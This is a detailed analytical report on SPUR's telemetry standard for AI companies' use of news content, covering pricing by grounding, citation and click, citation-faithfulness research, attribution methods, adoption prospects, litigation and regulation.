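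The same document recommends attaching a content hash to material that goes to AI systems. A hash is a short code calculated from the text, so changing even one word produces a different code. If a grounded event included a hash, the Courier could confirm which version of its article the company had recorded, but it still couldn't tell whether other events were missing. COUNTER hasn't brought outside AI companies into a shared reporting system either, though it lists doing so as a top priority.

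### SPUR's technical committee

SPUR has begun its own work on how to check the reports. Abu-Fadel reported that SPUR's first technical committee would meet on 15 October 2026 to discuss "auditing and evidencing", including how publishers can assess what AI systems report.

FuzeBox AI (2026), a vendor, announced that SPUR had named it a founding co-author of the committee, which would define how publishers can independently confirm AI companies' reports. The announcement is the company's own publicity, so it is useful mainly as a lead on the committee's purpose. Sweeting, writing four days after the planned meeting, listed SPUR's next steps as trials with industry partners, tools for AI companies and a licensing advisory board, but mentioned no result from the committee. By early December the committee did not appear to have published a method or a draft.

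Until there is an agreed way to check the figures, Langer advises treating them as a rough guide and not as a basis for invoices. Even then, they can mislead if the missing events are not random. If a company loses a quarter of its events at random, the Courier can still see which of its articles assistants use most. But if the company leaves out everything it loads from a cache, the mortgage explainer could drop from near the top of the list to the bottom. The committee could help most by specifying how long an AI company must keep a sample of its contexts, who chooses the sample, and how an auditor should search it for unreported uses.

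## How to turn the reports into a price

The standard doesn't set a price. Publishers get counts of what an AI company did with their articles, but they still have to decide which event to charge for and at what rate. The counts help more with choosing the event than with setting the rate, because they show how often the company uses an article but not how much it would pay to keep using it.

### What a month of events shows

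Suppose one AI company's reports to the Courier for a month contain 1,000,000 grounded events, 200,000 cited events and 4,000 clicks. Every event includes the article's address, so the Courier can sort the events by section without learning anything about users' questions.

| Section | Articles | Groundings | Citations | Clicks | Groundings per citation | Clicks per 1,000 citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
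| Personal finance | 400 | 500,000 | 50,000 | 1,500 | 10 | 30 |
| News | 3,000 | 300,000 | 120,000 | 1,200 | 2.5 | 10 |
| Sport | 1,600 | 200,000 | 30,000 | 1,300 | 6.7 | 43 |
| **Total** | **5,000** | **1,000,000** | **200,000** | **4,000** | **5** | **20** |

Personal finance makes up 8% of the articles but half of the groundings, so the Courier could price that section separately or leave it out of a cheap licence. *Pay-Per-Crawl Pricing for AI* (2026), which simulates sales of 8,939 articles to AI crawlers, argues that category labels are too crude for pricing because an article's value depends on how specific, timely and rich in data it is. The software it proposes reads each article before pricing it, which is probably more than a newspaper needs for its first contract.

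Heavy use doesn't guarantee a high price. If six other newspapers have mortgage explainers that are just as good, the AI company can drop the Courier's and lose very little. The Courier's strongest material is whatever assistants use often and can't easily get elsewhere. The reports show how often assistants use the material, but not how easily they could replace it.

The number of groundings per citation is a rough measure of uncredited use. In personal finance the assistant loads ten articles for each citation it gives, which is a good argument for charging by grounding. (The ratio can also fall below 1, since one grounded event may cover a long conversation with several citations.)

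Clicks matter because the AI company will say that the traffic it sends is already compensation. Here readers click once for every 50 citations. If one click in 200 leads to a subscription worth £100, the month's 4,000 clicks bring in £2,000, and the Courier can present that figure before the company gives a higher estimate.

To find its minimum price, the Courier has to compare licensing the company with blocking it. *When Search Eats the Web* (Peyronnet, 2026) models this choice. An open publisher keeps whatever search income AI answers haven't replaced, while a closed one earns subscriptions and other income, minus the cost of blocking. Suppose search used to bring the Courier £20,000 a month and AI answers have replaced 60% of it, leaving £8,000. If blocking would bring in £14,000 a month and cost £3,000, the Courier would end up with £11,000. That is £3,000 more than it earns by staying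 open, so a licence has to pay at least that much each month to be worth signing.

In Peyronnet's model, the best publishers leave the open web first, because better work earns more elsewhere while blocking costs every publisher the same. An AI company that pays all publishers a single rate could therefore lose the journalism it most wants. But publishers will find it hard to charge much for work that a developer can get in minutes, without asking, from a scraping service that offers free credits.

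### The same £4,000, charged three ways

Suppose the two sides settle on £4,000 for the month. They could reach it with any of three rates, which stop being equivalent as soon as the assistant changes. Here it starts citing half as many articles while loading just as many:

| Unit | Rate | First month | After citations halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding | 0.4p | £4,000 | £4,000 |
| Citation | 2p | £4,000 | £2,000 |
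| Click | £1 | £4,000 | About £2,000, if readers click the remaining links as often |

The assistant still uses the same amount of the Courier's journalism, but under payment per citation the Courier now gets 0.2p for each article loaded instead of 0.4p. The company may not have intended this. A designer who thought the answers looked cluttered could have halved the Courier's income without knowing that the contract existed.

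The unit also affects which journalists appear to earn the money. Personal finance brings in £2,000 and news £1,200 if the contract pays per grounding, but £1,000 and £2,400 if it pays per citation. An editor who moved staff to whichever section earned most would move them to personal finance under the first contract and to news under the second.

A mixed rate makes the change smaller. At 0.3p per grounding and 0.5p per citation, the first month still comes to £4,000, and halving the citations reduces it to £3,500. The company then has little to gain by hiding its sources, and the Courier still earns more when its name appears.

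### What each unit rewards

| Unit | How an AI company could cut its bill | How a publisher could raise its income |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Keep copies for longer, if cached copies don't count | Change pages often, so that copies go out of date |
| Grounding | Load fewer articles, or load free ones instead | Split one article into several pages |
| Token loaded | Load shorter passages | Write at greater length |
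| Citation | Credit fewer sources, or credit free ones | Write paragraphs that match common questions |
| Click | Answer so fully that nobody needs the link | Leave the key fact out of the text that AI software can read |
| Fixed fee | Use more articles for the same money | Nothing until renewal |

Retrieval is a poor unit for pricing because a company can reuse a cached copy as often as it likes, and the Courier can't check retrievals from the cache against its own log.

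Payment per citation charges the company for giving credit, even though publishers want it to do that more often. But users like to see sources, so the company can't drop them all to save money, and the Courier can check citations with test questions. Grounding is closer to actual use but much harder to check. In general, the better a unit measures use, the more the Courier has to trust reports from the company it is billing.

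Paying by the token is less precise than it looks. If the average grounding loads 1,600 tokens, £4,000 works out at £2.50 per million tokens. A company that improved its software to load only the best 400 tokens of each article would pay only £1,000, even if those 400 contained everything the answer needed.

Publishers would adapt too. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, collected 158,099 answers to commercial questions over 90 days and compared pages within the same website. Pages with a paragraph that closely matched one of the questions got more citations, about 15% more for each standard deviation of better matching. Question-and-answer blocks, summary boxes and author boxes, which search consultants often recommend, made no significant difference. So a newspaper probably can't raise its income much by reformatting its archive, but it could by publishing more articles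 on what people ask chatbots, which would benefit a personal finance desk more than a court reporter.

### Pages read and pages cited

Chen and Koudas also put 651 questions about home internet to a small ChatGPT model, GPT-5.4 nano, through OpenAI's developer interface, and repeated them 13 times. The interface lists the pages each search returned. On average the model consulted 26 pages per question and cited 3. It cited 44% of the pages its search ranked first, but 3.5% of those ranked 11th to 20th. The lists don't show how much of each page's text the model received, so the 26 pages are better counted as retrievals than as groundings.

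In a separate experiment, Chen and Koudas showed the model eight sources in different orders. It cited the same source in 60% of answers when that source came first and 43% when it came last. Google's Gemini showed no such effect. If newspapers were paid per citation, their income could therefore depend on the order in which OpenAI's software lists sources.

*The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied 13,929 answers from real conversations in March and April 2025. Perplexity's models typically visited 10 relevant pages and cited 5. Gemini gave no clickable source in 92% of its answers. When the study compared pairs of models on the same question, each extra page a model read added between 0.19 and 0.45 citations, depending on the model. Results differed more between versions of one company's product than between companies, which suggests that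 the gap between pages read and pages cited is largely a design choice.

In that study, GPT-4o appeared to cite almost every page it read, the best result of any model tested. Strauss and colleagues attribute this to its logs, which seemed to omit pages it had read but not cited. So when a company's reports to a publisher show about one grounding per citation, the assistant may cite an unusually large share of what it reads, or the company may be reporting only the cited articles, which users can already see.

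Two other studies count only citations. Zhang, He and Yao (2026), in *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption*, used 602 prompts, and *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) audited four search products. Together with the studies above, they give very different numbers of cited pages per answer:

| Study | ChatGPT | Google | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strauss and colleagues (median) | 2 | 0 | 5 |
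| Zhang and colleagues (mean) | 6.9 | 12.1 | 16.4 |
| *Synthetic Sources?* (mean) | 14.7 | 7.3 | 7.9 |
| Chen and Koudas (mean, full 90 days) | 2.0 | 10.1 | 0.3 |

ChatGPT cites the fewest sources in one of these studies and the most in another. The researchers used different questions, product versions and ways of counting, so the table can't be used to rank the companies by how many sources they cite. Setting a rate per citation is risky because the number of citations can change between versions. A price of 2p per citation may seem fair when a version cites three pages, but if the next version cites twelve, the company will pay four times as much and want to renegotiate. A contract should name the product that the rate applies to and say when the parties will review it.

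### Whether the answer used what it cited

A citation can be accurate without showing where the answer came from. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) gives the example of a model that writes, from its training, that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then cites a document containing the same fact. The citation is correct because the document supports the sentence, but it isn't "faithful" because the model would have written the same sentence without the document.

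In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) tested how easily a model can be made to cite the wrong source. They gave Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, a question and five passages, and had it end every sentence with one citation. They then copied four words from its answer into a passage it hadn't cited and ran the question again. In one case, the model had correctly cited an article about Heath Ledger to support its answer that he played the Joker. After the change, it gave the same answer but cited the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, which never mentioned Ledger's film.

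The citation moved to the altered passage for about 14% of claims on two sets of Wikipedia-based questions, 9% on a third, and 3% on questions based on web pages. Three search-trained versions of the model did no better overall. Khan and Bhuyan conclude that roughly one citation in seven is unfaithful on Wikipedia questions. That seems a little strong, since the test shows how often planted words can attract a citation, and ordinary passages don't contain any. Larger commercial models may also behave differently. Still, if another newspaper rewrites the Courier's story, a model that cites by matching words can credit that newspaper instead of the Courier.

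I think an unfaithful citation can still have some value. If an assistant can already explain how fixed-rate mortgages work and cites the Courier so that the user can check the explanation, the Courier has provided a service, though a smaller one than supplying the answer.

Accurate citations can reflect very different amounts of use. Zhang and colleagues scored each cited page from 0 to 1 by how often, how early and how widely the answer referred to it, and by how much the answer's wording overlapped with the page's. Pages that ChatGPT cited averaged 0.27, against about 0.06 for Google and Perplexity. News pages averaged 0.07 and encyclopedia pages 0.21. The score is a proxy, and it misses articles that shaped an answer without any of their wording appearing in it. But the results suggest that, under a flat price per citation, a publisher would be paid the same for a passing mention as for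 an answer's main source.

### Measuring an article's share of an answer

One test, called leave-one-out, is to remove one article from the context, generate the answer again and see what changes. It works badly when sources overlap, as news reports nearly always do. If the Courier and a rival, the Herald, both report the new interest rate, removing either article leaves the answer unchanged, so both score zero even though the answer needed that fact.

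The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint reward, deals with this. It adds the articles one at a time, records how much each improves the answer when added, and averages the result over every possible order. The Courier and the Herald would each get half the credit for the interest rate, because each comes first in half the orders. But the method can take a lot of computation, because the number of combinations to test rises from 16 with four articles to 1,024 with ten and about 67 million with 26.

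*MaxShapley* (Patel, Zhou and Fanti, 2025) describes a method that needs less computation. A language model splits the finished answer into key points and scores how well each article supports each point. The value of any group of articles is the weighted sum of the group's best score on each point. Simple arithmetic then gives each article's exact share.

Suppose the answer has two equally important points, one about the interest rate and one about mortgages. The Courier and the Herald both fully support the first point, so they split it equally. On the second, the Courier scores 1 and the Herald 0.4. They each get half of the first 0.4, and the Courier alone gets the remaining 0.6, so the Courier gets 0.8 in total and the Herald 0.2. Averaged over the two points, the Courier's share is 65% and the Herald's is 35%. If the answer earned publishers 1p, the Courier would get 0.65p.

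On 295 questions with six candidate sources each, the method agreed well with people's judgements of which sources were relevant. It used less than 6% as many tokens as a full Shapley calculation. Its rankings matched the full calculation's less closely on ordinary web pages, which are messier than the curated test sets.

A larger limitation for anyone who wants to pay by influence is that Patel and colleagues score whether an article supports the answer, not whether the model used it. An article the model ignored could therefore earn money by agreeing with one it relied on. The method also needs the user's question and the full answer, which the standard's minimal privacy level withholds, so the AI company would have to run the calculation itself or let an auditor run it on a sample.

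None of these methods accounts for what an article cost to produce, as *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) points out. A six-month investigation and a rewritten press release earn the same amount if each supplies one equally useful sentence.

### Facts that many newspapers report

Publishers' coverage overlaps far beyond the articles in one context. *Paying for Information, Not for Clicks* (Mobius, Braghieri and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,974 search queries about the war between the United States and Iran, all from one hour on 28 June 2026. It broke the news coverage into single facts and comments and recorded which of 1,375 publishers had carried each one. On average, 35 publishers had carried a fact that appeared in an answer, and about six had carried a comment that did.

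They compared three ways to divide the money:

| Rule | Share going to established news organisations | Share going to the top 50 publishers |
|---|---|---|
| Split equally among everyone who carried the fact | 42% | 50% |
| Pay whoever published it first | 46–50% | 69% |
| Pay for what the answer couldn't do without | 50% | 64% |

If a fact earns £1 and 35 publishers carried it, an equal split gives each of them less than 3p, including the newspaper that broke the story. Paying the first publisher gives that newspaper the whole pound, but it leaves 35% of the contributing publishers with nothing and therefore with little reason to join. It also depends on accurate publication times. Only a third of the established publishers' pages had an exact one, and one specialist website rose from 95th place to 4th, apparently because its pages carried early timestamps. (Microsoft, which employs several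 of the researchers, runs a content marketplace and so has an interest in how this question comes out. The war was also an unusually heavily covered story.)

When Mobius and colleagues looked only at the articles retrieved for each query, 86% of the facts and comments seemed to come from a single publisher, and the three rules paid out almost identically. SPUR's events are also limited to the articles an assistant retrieves. If it loads the Herald's rewrite of a Courier scoop, the Herald gets the grounded event and the Courier gets nothing. Paying for original reporting would need a shared index of who published what and when, which neither the events nor a better rate can replace.

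### Fixed fees and Le Monde's objection

A fixed fee avoids most of these problems. The AI company gains nothing that month by leaving events out of its reports, and the newspaper can rely on the income to hire people. The company also has no reason to choose a free explainer over the Courier's, since using the Courier's again costs nothing extra.

Payment by use is much less steady. In Chen and Koudas's data, ChatGPT's citation counts in one fortnight explained only 14% of the variation between pages of the same website in a fortnight ten weeks later. An article that earned well in July might earn almost nothing in September. Totals for a whole newspaper should be steadier, but payments to a local paper with a few popular articles would still vary noticeably.

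Le Monde's deals already give it the security of a guaranteed minimum, and none of Buttle's three replies to Louis Dreyfus is a reason to give that up.

Buttle thinks OpenAI was paying to remove a legal threat. If so, the payment is worth only as much as that threat, and Le Monde would need another argument for its next payment if a court ruled that AI answers may use news without permission.

He also told Langer that the deal "gives the illusion of control", because OpenAI will use the articles anyway. This isn't enough to support his argument, because telemetry doesn't give a publisher control either, and being paid for the articles is better than having an accurate count of them.

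He is right that a publisher can do both. Counting becomes more useful if the payment can rise above the minimum, because without a count Le Monde has to take the AI company's word for whether it is owed more.

Dreyfus has the stronger argument for the next year or two. Cosmin Ene, who advocates payment per use, told Langer that he expects no meaningful revenue from it for 12 to 24 months, and Buttle gave no forecast. A publisher with a guaranteed offer should take it and ask for grounding-level reports in the same contract, since they may cost little to add and will be useful at renewal.

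The two approaches also combine well. Suppose the Courier gets 0.4p per grounding, with a minimum of £3,000 a month. At 1,000,000 groundings it earns £4,000, and at 2,000,000 it earns £8,000. If the company reports only 500,000, the Courier still gets £3,000 instead of £2,000, so the minimum also limits how much the company can save by underreporting.

### What usage-based deals pay

Companies have said more about how they will calculate payments than about how much they pay. In February 2026 Microsoft announced a marketplace that pays publishers for "delivered value", with the Associated Press, Condé Nast, Vox Media and USA Today's owner among the first partners. Mobius and colleagues note that the announcement did not specify how to calculate that value. Cloudflare's Pay Per Crawl, launched in July 2025, and a similar system Amazon introduced in 2026 let each publisher set its own price,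 but they charge for access, not for how the content is used afterwards.

Perplexity published payment terms in August 2025, when it announced Comet Plus, a subscription at $5 a month. It promised publishers 80% of the revenue, starting with a pool of $42.5 million, and said it would divide the money according to visits, citations and actions by its agents. Publishers would therefore share about $4 per subscriber per month, however many questions the subscriber asks. If only citations counted, each would earn 1 cent if one person's questions produced 400 of them, and half a cent if they produced 800. Yahoo's licence with the Internet Licensing Collective also divides a fixed sum by use. Under either arrangement, a newspaper's income depends on its share of the total, so to check its payment it needs to know everyone else's total as well as its own events.

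*Pay-Per-Crawl Pricing for AI* assumes a price of $0.004 per crawler view for its simulation. No AI company agreed to pay that price, so readers should be careful about treating it as a market rate.

Until more terms are public, a publisher can at least convert every offer into the same unit. A flat £36,000 a year is £3,000 a month, or 0.3p for each of the Courier's 1,000,000 monthly groundings. A rival offer of 1.2p per citation would bring in £2,400 a month from 200,000 citations, which is less than the flat fee even though 1.2p is four times 0.3p.

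## Whether AI companies will adopt the standard

Two months after SPUR released version 1.0, no AI company appeared to have publicly promised to send the five events. A few intermediaries plan to, but they can see little of what happens to an article after it is fetched.

| Company | Position by early December 2026 | What it could report |
|---|---|---|
| TollBit, Redpine, MonetizationOS | Told SPUR that they plan to build the five events into their products | Mainly fetches through their own systems |
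| Fastly | Gave feedback on the draft | Fetches through its network |
| Cloudflare | Has held talks with SPUR | Fetches through its network |
| Microsoft | Gave feedback on the draft and has an invitation to SPUR's advisory board | All five events |
| Google, OpenAI, Anthropic | Have held talks with SPUR and have invitations to the board | All five events |
| Meta | Has an invitation to the board | All five events |
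| Mistral | Has held talks with SPUR | All five events |

Reported talks between SPUR and AI companies may have involved little engagement with the standard. The Independent Media Association listed OpenAI among the companies in discussions with SPUR over the summer, but Abu-Fadel quotes Springer as saying in October, "By no means did OpenAI come and comment on our standard". Springer added only that OpenAI knows about it. Buttle told Langer in July that he was having "super interesting conversations with the largest players", but wouldn't name them.

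Buttle says SPUR deliberately started with the companies that connect publishers to AI companies. They were easier to persuade because they need publishers as customers. A marketplace could in turn put pressure on AI companies by selling articles only to those that report how they use them, but a buyer who disliked that condition could go to another marketplace or to a scraper.

### The advisory board and the pilots

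SPUR announced a Licensing Advisory Board alongside version 1.0. The announcement, which Sweeting quotes, limits membership to organisations that run the technical infrastructure between publishers and AI systems, and those that license journalism for AI or plan to. Springer expected about 20 members and a first meeting in October. Google told Digiday that it "frequently" engages with SPUR and other associations, but made no commitment. The other four invited companies didn't reply before publication.

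By early December, SPUR did not appear to have announced a meeting, a list of members or the name of any company taking part in a pilot. The board may have met privately, and companies involved in lawsuits have good reason to keep quiet about meeting with publishers, so the silence is only weak evidence that they refused.

Even a full board wouldn't show that AI companies intend to adopt the standard. A seat requires very little of a company and gives it a chance to argue for looser definitions and lower reporting levels. SPUR needs to have that argument at some point, because publishers wrote version 1.0 and AI companies would have to run it. But an announcement that names a product, the events it will report and a starting date would be much stronger evidence that a company intends to adopt the standard.

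Even a small pilot, in which one assistant sent five newspapers its grounded events for a month, could show whether cached articles appear in the data, whether the counts match the newspapers' test questions and how much work the reporting takes. A pilot that covered only retrievals would mostly repeat what is already in the newspapers' server logs.

### What the companies offer instead

Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have started introducing their own reports on how they use content, according to Springer. These reports are the standard's most direct competition, because a publisher that already has a free dashboard may push less hard for the standard.

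Microsoft opened a preview of one, called AI Performance, in February 2026. It is part of Bing Webmaster Tools, a free service that shows website owners how their sites appear in Bing. AI Performance counts how often Microsoft's AI answers cite a site, lists the cited pages and gives a sample of the search phrases that led to them. Microsoft calls those phrases "grounding queries", which could mislead anyone who knows SPUR's terms, because the phrases relate to cited content. In the example about interest rates, the Courier would see its news report but not the mortgage explainer, which the assistant loaded from its cache and never credited.

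In one respect, Microsoft gives publishers more than SPUR's minimal privacy level would, because search phrases show roughly what people wanted to know. An editor deciding what to commission might reasonably prefer the phrases to a precise count of groundings, though a sales director pricing a licence would not.

OpenAI's ChatGPT adds a label to many of its outgoing links, so a publisher's ordinary analytics software can identify readers who came from ChatGPT. The label covers the most common kind of engaged event, but it doesn't identify the conversation, so the publisher can't connect the click with the other articles ChatGPT used.

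Google is testing payments to publishers for what they contribute to AI answers. Abu-Fadel notes that the programme is separate from SPUR and that the standard doesn't verify the payouts. Google has to measure contributions in order to pay for them, so it can probably produce the kind of figures SPUR wants. But a publisher learns much less from a payment than from a count. If the Courier received £3,000 one month and £2,000 the next, it couldn't tell whether Google had used fewer of its articles, used more of other publishers' articles, or changed the formula.

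An AI company that runs its own report decides what counts as a use, how far back the figures go and when to change the method. A publisher that deals with five AI companies would have five sets of figures that it couldn't add together or compare. This inconvenience falls almost entirely on the publisher, so the companies are unlikely to fix it without some other reason.

### Access to journalism worth paying for

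Buttle's main commercial argument, as he put it to Langer, is that AI companies that refuse to report their use will probably lose access to the best material online. The argument works only if a company wants the journalism and has no easier way to get it.

There is decent evidence that AI companies want the standard. Tobitt counts about 20 licensing deals between OpenAI and publishers. The New York Times' deal with Amazon lets Amazon show summaries and short excerpts in real time in products such as Alexa, and train models on the paper's work, so Amazon is paying partly for the kind of use that SPUR's events describe.

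The second condition is much weaker, because using scraping services such as Exa and Parallel is quicker than asking for permission. These services get past publishers' defences and give AI companies clean text through an ordinary software connection. A developer with a deadline will use one, and may not think of it as a decision about copyright.

SPUR wants to close this route by improving publishers' defences and embarrassing the services. Some members have been attacking their own sites as a scraper would, to learn which protections work, and SPUR plans to publish a version of the results. Speaking about businesses built on infringement, Buttle told Digiday, "We should start to call that out for what it is." Publicity probably works best on the services' largest customers. A bank or big software company that buys an AI product has lawyers who can ask where the text came from, and it has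 more reputation to lose than a small start-up.

Withholding articles also works better when the journalism is hard to replace. In the study of Iran war coverage described in the section on pricing, an average of 35 publishers had carried each fact in an answer. If all of SPUR's 80 or so members refused access, an assistant could still get most such facts elsewhere. It would have more trouble replacing an investigation, an original dataset or a well-known columnist, so these are the most useful things for publishers to withhold from AI companies that won't report how they use content.

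### Dependence on search

Google is harder for publishers to refuse than other AI companies, because blocking its main crawler would remove a newspaper from ordinary search results as well as from AI answers. Digiday reports that most publishers still don't block it because they depend on search.

That dependence is shrinking. Google referrals to publishers have fallen by 33% globally, according to Reuters Institute figures in The Straits Times' *NYT, Economist among publishers joining coalition to curb unpaid AI use* (2026). On the figures from the pricing section, a 33% fall in search income would still not make it worthwhile for the Courier to leave. It used to earn £20,000 a month from search, so it would still earn £13,400 by staying open to AI companies, compared with £11,000 if it blocked them. Blocking would earn more only if search income fell by more than 45%.

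An average publisher in the Courier's position would be bluffing if it threatened to leave today, but perhaps not in a year or two. By then it would also have less money to pay lawyers and to get through the months without search traffic. Publishers with many subscribers can leave sooner than those that depend on advertising, and a coalition that contains both may find it hard to agree on when to leave.

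Google can use the delay to offer its own terms. A publisher that joins Google's payment pilot gets some money while keeping its place in search, which gives it another reason to stay with Google.

### What reporting would cost an AI company

The technical cost looks small. In the earlier example, an assistant sent 18 events for one question, which would come to 1.8 billion events a day for 100 million daily questions. At about 300 bytes each, that is 540 gigabytes a day and just under 200 terabytes a year. Ordinary cloud storage costs roughly 2 cents per gigabyte a month, so by the end of the first year the company would be paying about $4,000 a month to store everything. Engineers' time, a privacy review and processing the events would cost far more, but still not much for a company that trains frontier models.

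Paying for the uses would cost much more than the telemetry. Suppose those 100 million questions each involve four grounded articles, and every publisher charges the Courier's invented rate of 0.4p. The bill would be £1.6 million a day, or about £580 million a year. The real figure would be lower because many pages are free and publishers would compete on price. Still, the comparison suggests that a company that calls telemetry too expensive is probably more worried about paying publishers than about running the system. Sweeting similarly points out that SPUR wants AI developers to change how they operate just as investors are pressing them to show returns on trillions of spending.

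The reports could also hurt a company in court. A signed record that an assistant loaded a newspaper's articles a million times without permission would give the newspaper evidence that its lawyers would otherwise have to gather themselves. OpenAI has about as many active lawsuits from publishers as it has deals with them, so it seems to have little reason to volunteer such records to a publisher it has no deal with. If it does have a deal with the publisher, the records would mostly show that it kept to the contract.

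AI companies are therefore more likely to adopt the standard through individual licences than through a general announcement. This would help publishers that already have deals, but not those whose articles AI companies use without permission, even though they have the most to learn from the reports.

### What a court could change

Buttle told Langer that a US court ruling setting a precedent on retrieval-augmented generation would do the most to speed up licensing. He argues that if retrieving an article and building an answer from it carried a serious legal cost, licensing would become the cheaper option and a market would have to form.

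The mechanism is plausible, but the settlement that people usually cite is weak evidence for it. Sweeting points to the largest copyright settlement ever, in which Anthropic agreed to pay book authors and publishers $1.5 billion over copies it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The judge had already ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use (the US rule that allows some copying without permission). An assistant fetching a news page from a public website raises different questions. Sweeting also cites media reports that nearly a third of the draft prospectus for Anthropic's share sale deals with risks, including legal liability. Lawyers write these sections to be exhaustive, so their length is weak evidence of how worried the company is.

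Many of the newspapers' cases are about training, or mix training with retrieval. USA Today and several affiliated newspapers sued OpenAI over AI training in early October. The Media Copilot values the suit at $250 million and says it involves 19 publications. The New York Times' case against OpenAI had not reached trial after nearly three years. The Times' later suit against Perplexity may be more useful to SPUR, because Perplexity's main product searches the web and answers from what it finds.

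A court could also rule that retrieving and summarising news is fair use. AI companies would then lose much of their legal reason to license it, and publishers would have to rely on technical measures to protect their work. If publishers won instead, AI companies would probably appeal, and they could wait for the result before changing anything.

A settlement could get publishers telemetry sooner. It sets no precedent, but the two sides can agree to almost any terms, including a duty to report groundings. A publisher already suing an AI company should probably ask for these reports, because few other things it could win would also help it in the next negotiation.

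### What regulators could require

Sweeting doubts that governments will help much, since laws that require one particular technical standard have a poor record. But regulators could order a company to tell publishers how it uses their work without prescribing a format, and SPUR's standard would then be a convenient way to comply.

France has come closest to requiring such disclosure. Its 2019 law on press publishers' rights already obliges online platforms to give publishers the information they need to assess what they are owed. *Seven publisher groups ask EU, Canada to act on AI search summaries* (Rijo, 2026) reports that on 8 July 2026 the French competition authority ordered Meta to resume negotiating in good faith and to hand over data on payments within 15 days. The order didn't require anything like SPUR's five events, but it shows that a regulator can set a deadline of days for information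 that publishers have failed to get by asking.

The French newspaper alliance that complained about Meta filed a complaint against Google with the authority on 11 August, 20 days after Google launched its AI summaries in France. If the authority decides that publishers have a right to information about the use of their work for grounding, Google could have to supply something close to a grounded event, at least in France.

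The European Commission has been investigating Google's use of publishers' content for AI since 9 December 2025, under the EU rule against abuse of a dominant position. These investigations often take years and can end with binding changes to a company's behaviour. But the first concern in this one is whether Google uses its power in search to get content for AI on unfair terms, and the Commission could address that without requiring Google to tell publishers how often its AI uses their content.

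Meta removed the word "train" from the crawling clause in its terms. On 23 October, the European Publishers Council asked the European Commission to halt the new terms before 20 November, arguing that they still allowed training, fine-tuning and AI-generated answers. If a company can describe its uses of content this loosely, publishers can't tell from its terms which telemetry events they should receive.

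The UK's Competition and Markets Authority gave Google "strategic market status" in search in October 2025, which lets the regulator set rules for how Google treats other businesses. In January 2026 it proposed letting publishers keep their content out of Google's AI summaries. This opt-out could help SPUR more than a rule requiring Google to report how it uses content. A newspaper that could refuse the summaries without losing search traffic could offer to allow its content in them in exchange for those reports.

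Seven trade groups for newspapers and magazines in Europe and Canada made a more general appeal on 26 October. They asked for a "firm commitment to framework conditions" for independent media in the joint declaration of the EU-Canada summit, due to open in Montreal three days later. The groups want publishers to be able to decide who uses their work, see how it is used and get paid. But Rijo notes that their statement names no technology company and cites no draft law. Even if the leaders adopted that wording, it wouldn't oblige AI companies to send any events, though the groups could quote it when the EU or Canada next drafts a law on AI and the press.

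### Whether publishers can hold together

No single newspaper can make OpenAI or Google accept its terms, so SPUR's plan depends on dozens of newspapers asking for the same thing. Scott Messer, who runs the consultancy Messer Media, told Digiday that "a divided set of publishers cannot battle the forces of LLMs". He thinks publishers have to share the work of enforcement as well as the standard, and that until AI companies take part seriously, the best publishers can do is keep adding pressure from every side.

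Members have a strong temptation to break ranks. If most of them insist on reports, an AI company can offer one newspaper a quick deal that doesn't require any. That newspaper gets money its rivals don't, and the AI company needs the other members less. Publishers' earlier advertising alliances failed partly for reasons like this. Alessandro De Zanche gives SPUR a better chance, but even he concedes that not all the people now in charge understand licensing yet.

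SPUR has made it easier for members to act together by leaving price out. They don't have to agree on what an article is worth, only to ask for the same reporting clause, which a newspaper can do with little effort. The coalition has less freedom to organise a boycott, because competition law in the UK, the EU and the US limits agreements between rivals to refuse to deal with a customer. Each member would need to decide for itself whom to block. Digiday describes the idea as publishers moving "in lockstep" on blocks as well as standards, but a publisher should take legal advice before coordinating blocks with others.

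### The DVD comparison

Sweeting compares SPUR with DVD encryption, which he thinks is the one case where a copyright industry got control of the machines that play its work. Hollywood studios encrypted films on DVD with a system called CSS. Manufacturers needed a CSS licence before their players could show the films, and the studios used the licence to dictate what the players could do.

SPUR has no equivalent of CSS, the encryption that stopped DVD players without a licensed key from playing discs. An AI assistant that sends no telemetry events can still read most news pages. The nearest thing publishers have is access control, such as a paywall or RSL's licence server, which would give a page only to software with a valid licence. The standard could set the conditions for using that licence, but publishers would still have to build the access control.

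Sweeting himself asks whether SPUR's efforts are "too little, too late", because AI companies had already built their products and shaped people's habits when it began. Warner Bros. and the mostly Japanese manufacturers, by contrast, launched the DVD together, so the conditions were in place before anyone owned a player. He was sceptical in March, when the coalition had five British members, but has since conceded that it has made undeniable progress.

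Publishers have more power to set conditions on retrieval than on training, because models have already learned from their archives and publishers can't undo that. But an assistant needs today's articles to answer questions about today's interest rates, so publishers get a new chance to set conditions every day. Their position is weaker for older explainers, which AI companies may already have cached.

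The history of CSS is also somewhat encouraging. People soon cracked the encryption and copied films illegally, but the manufacturers that sold DVD players in ordinary shops kept to the licence. They were large, visible companies, and US law had banned tools for breaking such encryption. CSS therefore controlled the companies that mattered most commercially, even though it didn't stop illegal copying. SPUR could likewise succeed with OpenAI, Google and Microsoft while hundreds of small scrapers ignored it, but only if those three had as much to lose as the manufacturers did.

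### Who might go first

Microsoft seems the most likely of the five invited companies to adopt the standard. It gave feedback on the draft, already shows publishers their citations, and runs a marketplace where publishers are promised payment for use of their work. Sending events to those publishers would only modestly extend what it does now. Smaller AI search products are also good candidates. Yahoo's licence with the Internet Licensing Collective, which Guaglione reported in November, already depends on counting how its search engine uses each publisher's work, so Yahoo would need to change the format of that data and who receives it more than its software.

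Google has the least reason to adopt the standard quickly, because it can reach most newspapers through search and is building its own payment scheme. It could still do so if a regulator told it to.

OpenAI is harder to predict, and the best evidence will come from the renewals of its deals with publishers. When its deals with the Guardian and the Financial Times expire, the two newspapers can ask for a clause on grounded events. They have more bargaining power than most of SPUR's members, so if they can't get the clause, a local newspaper almost certainly won't.
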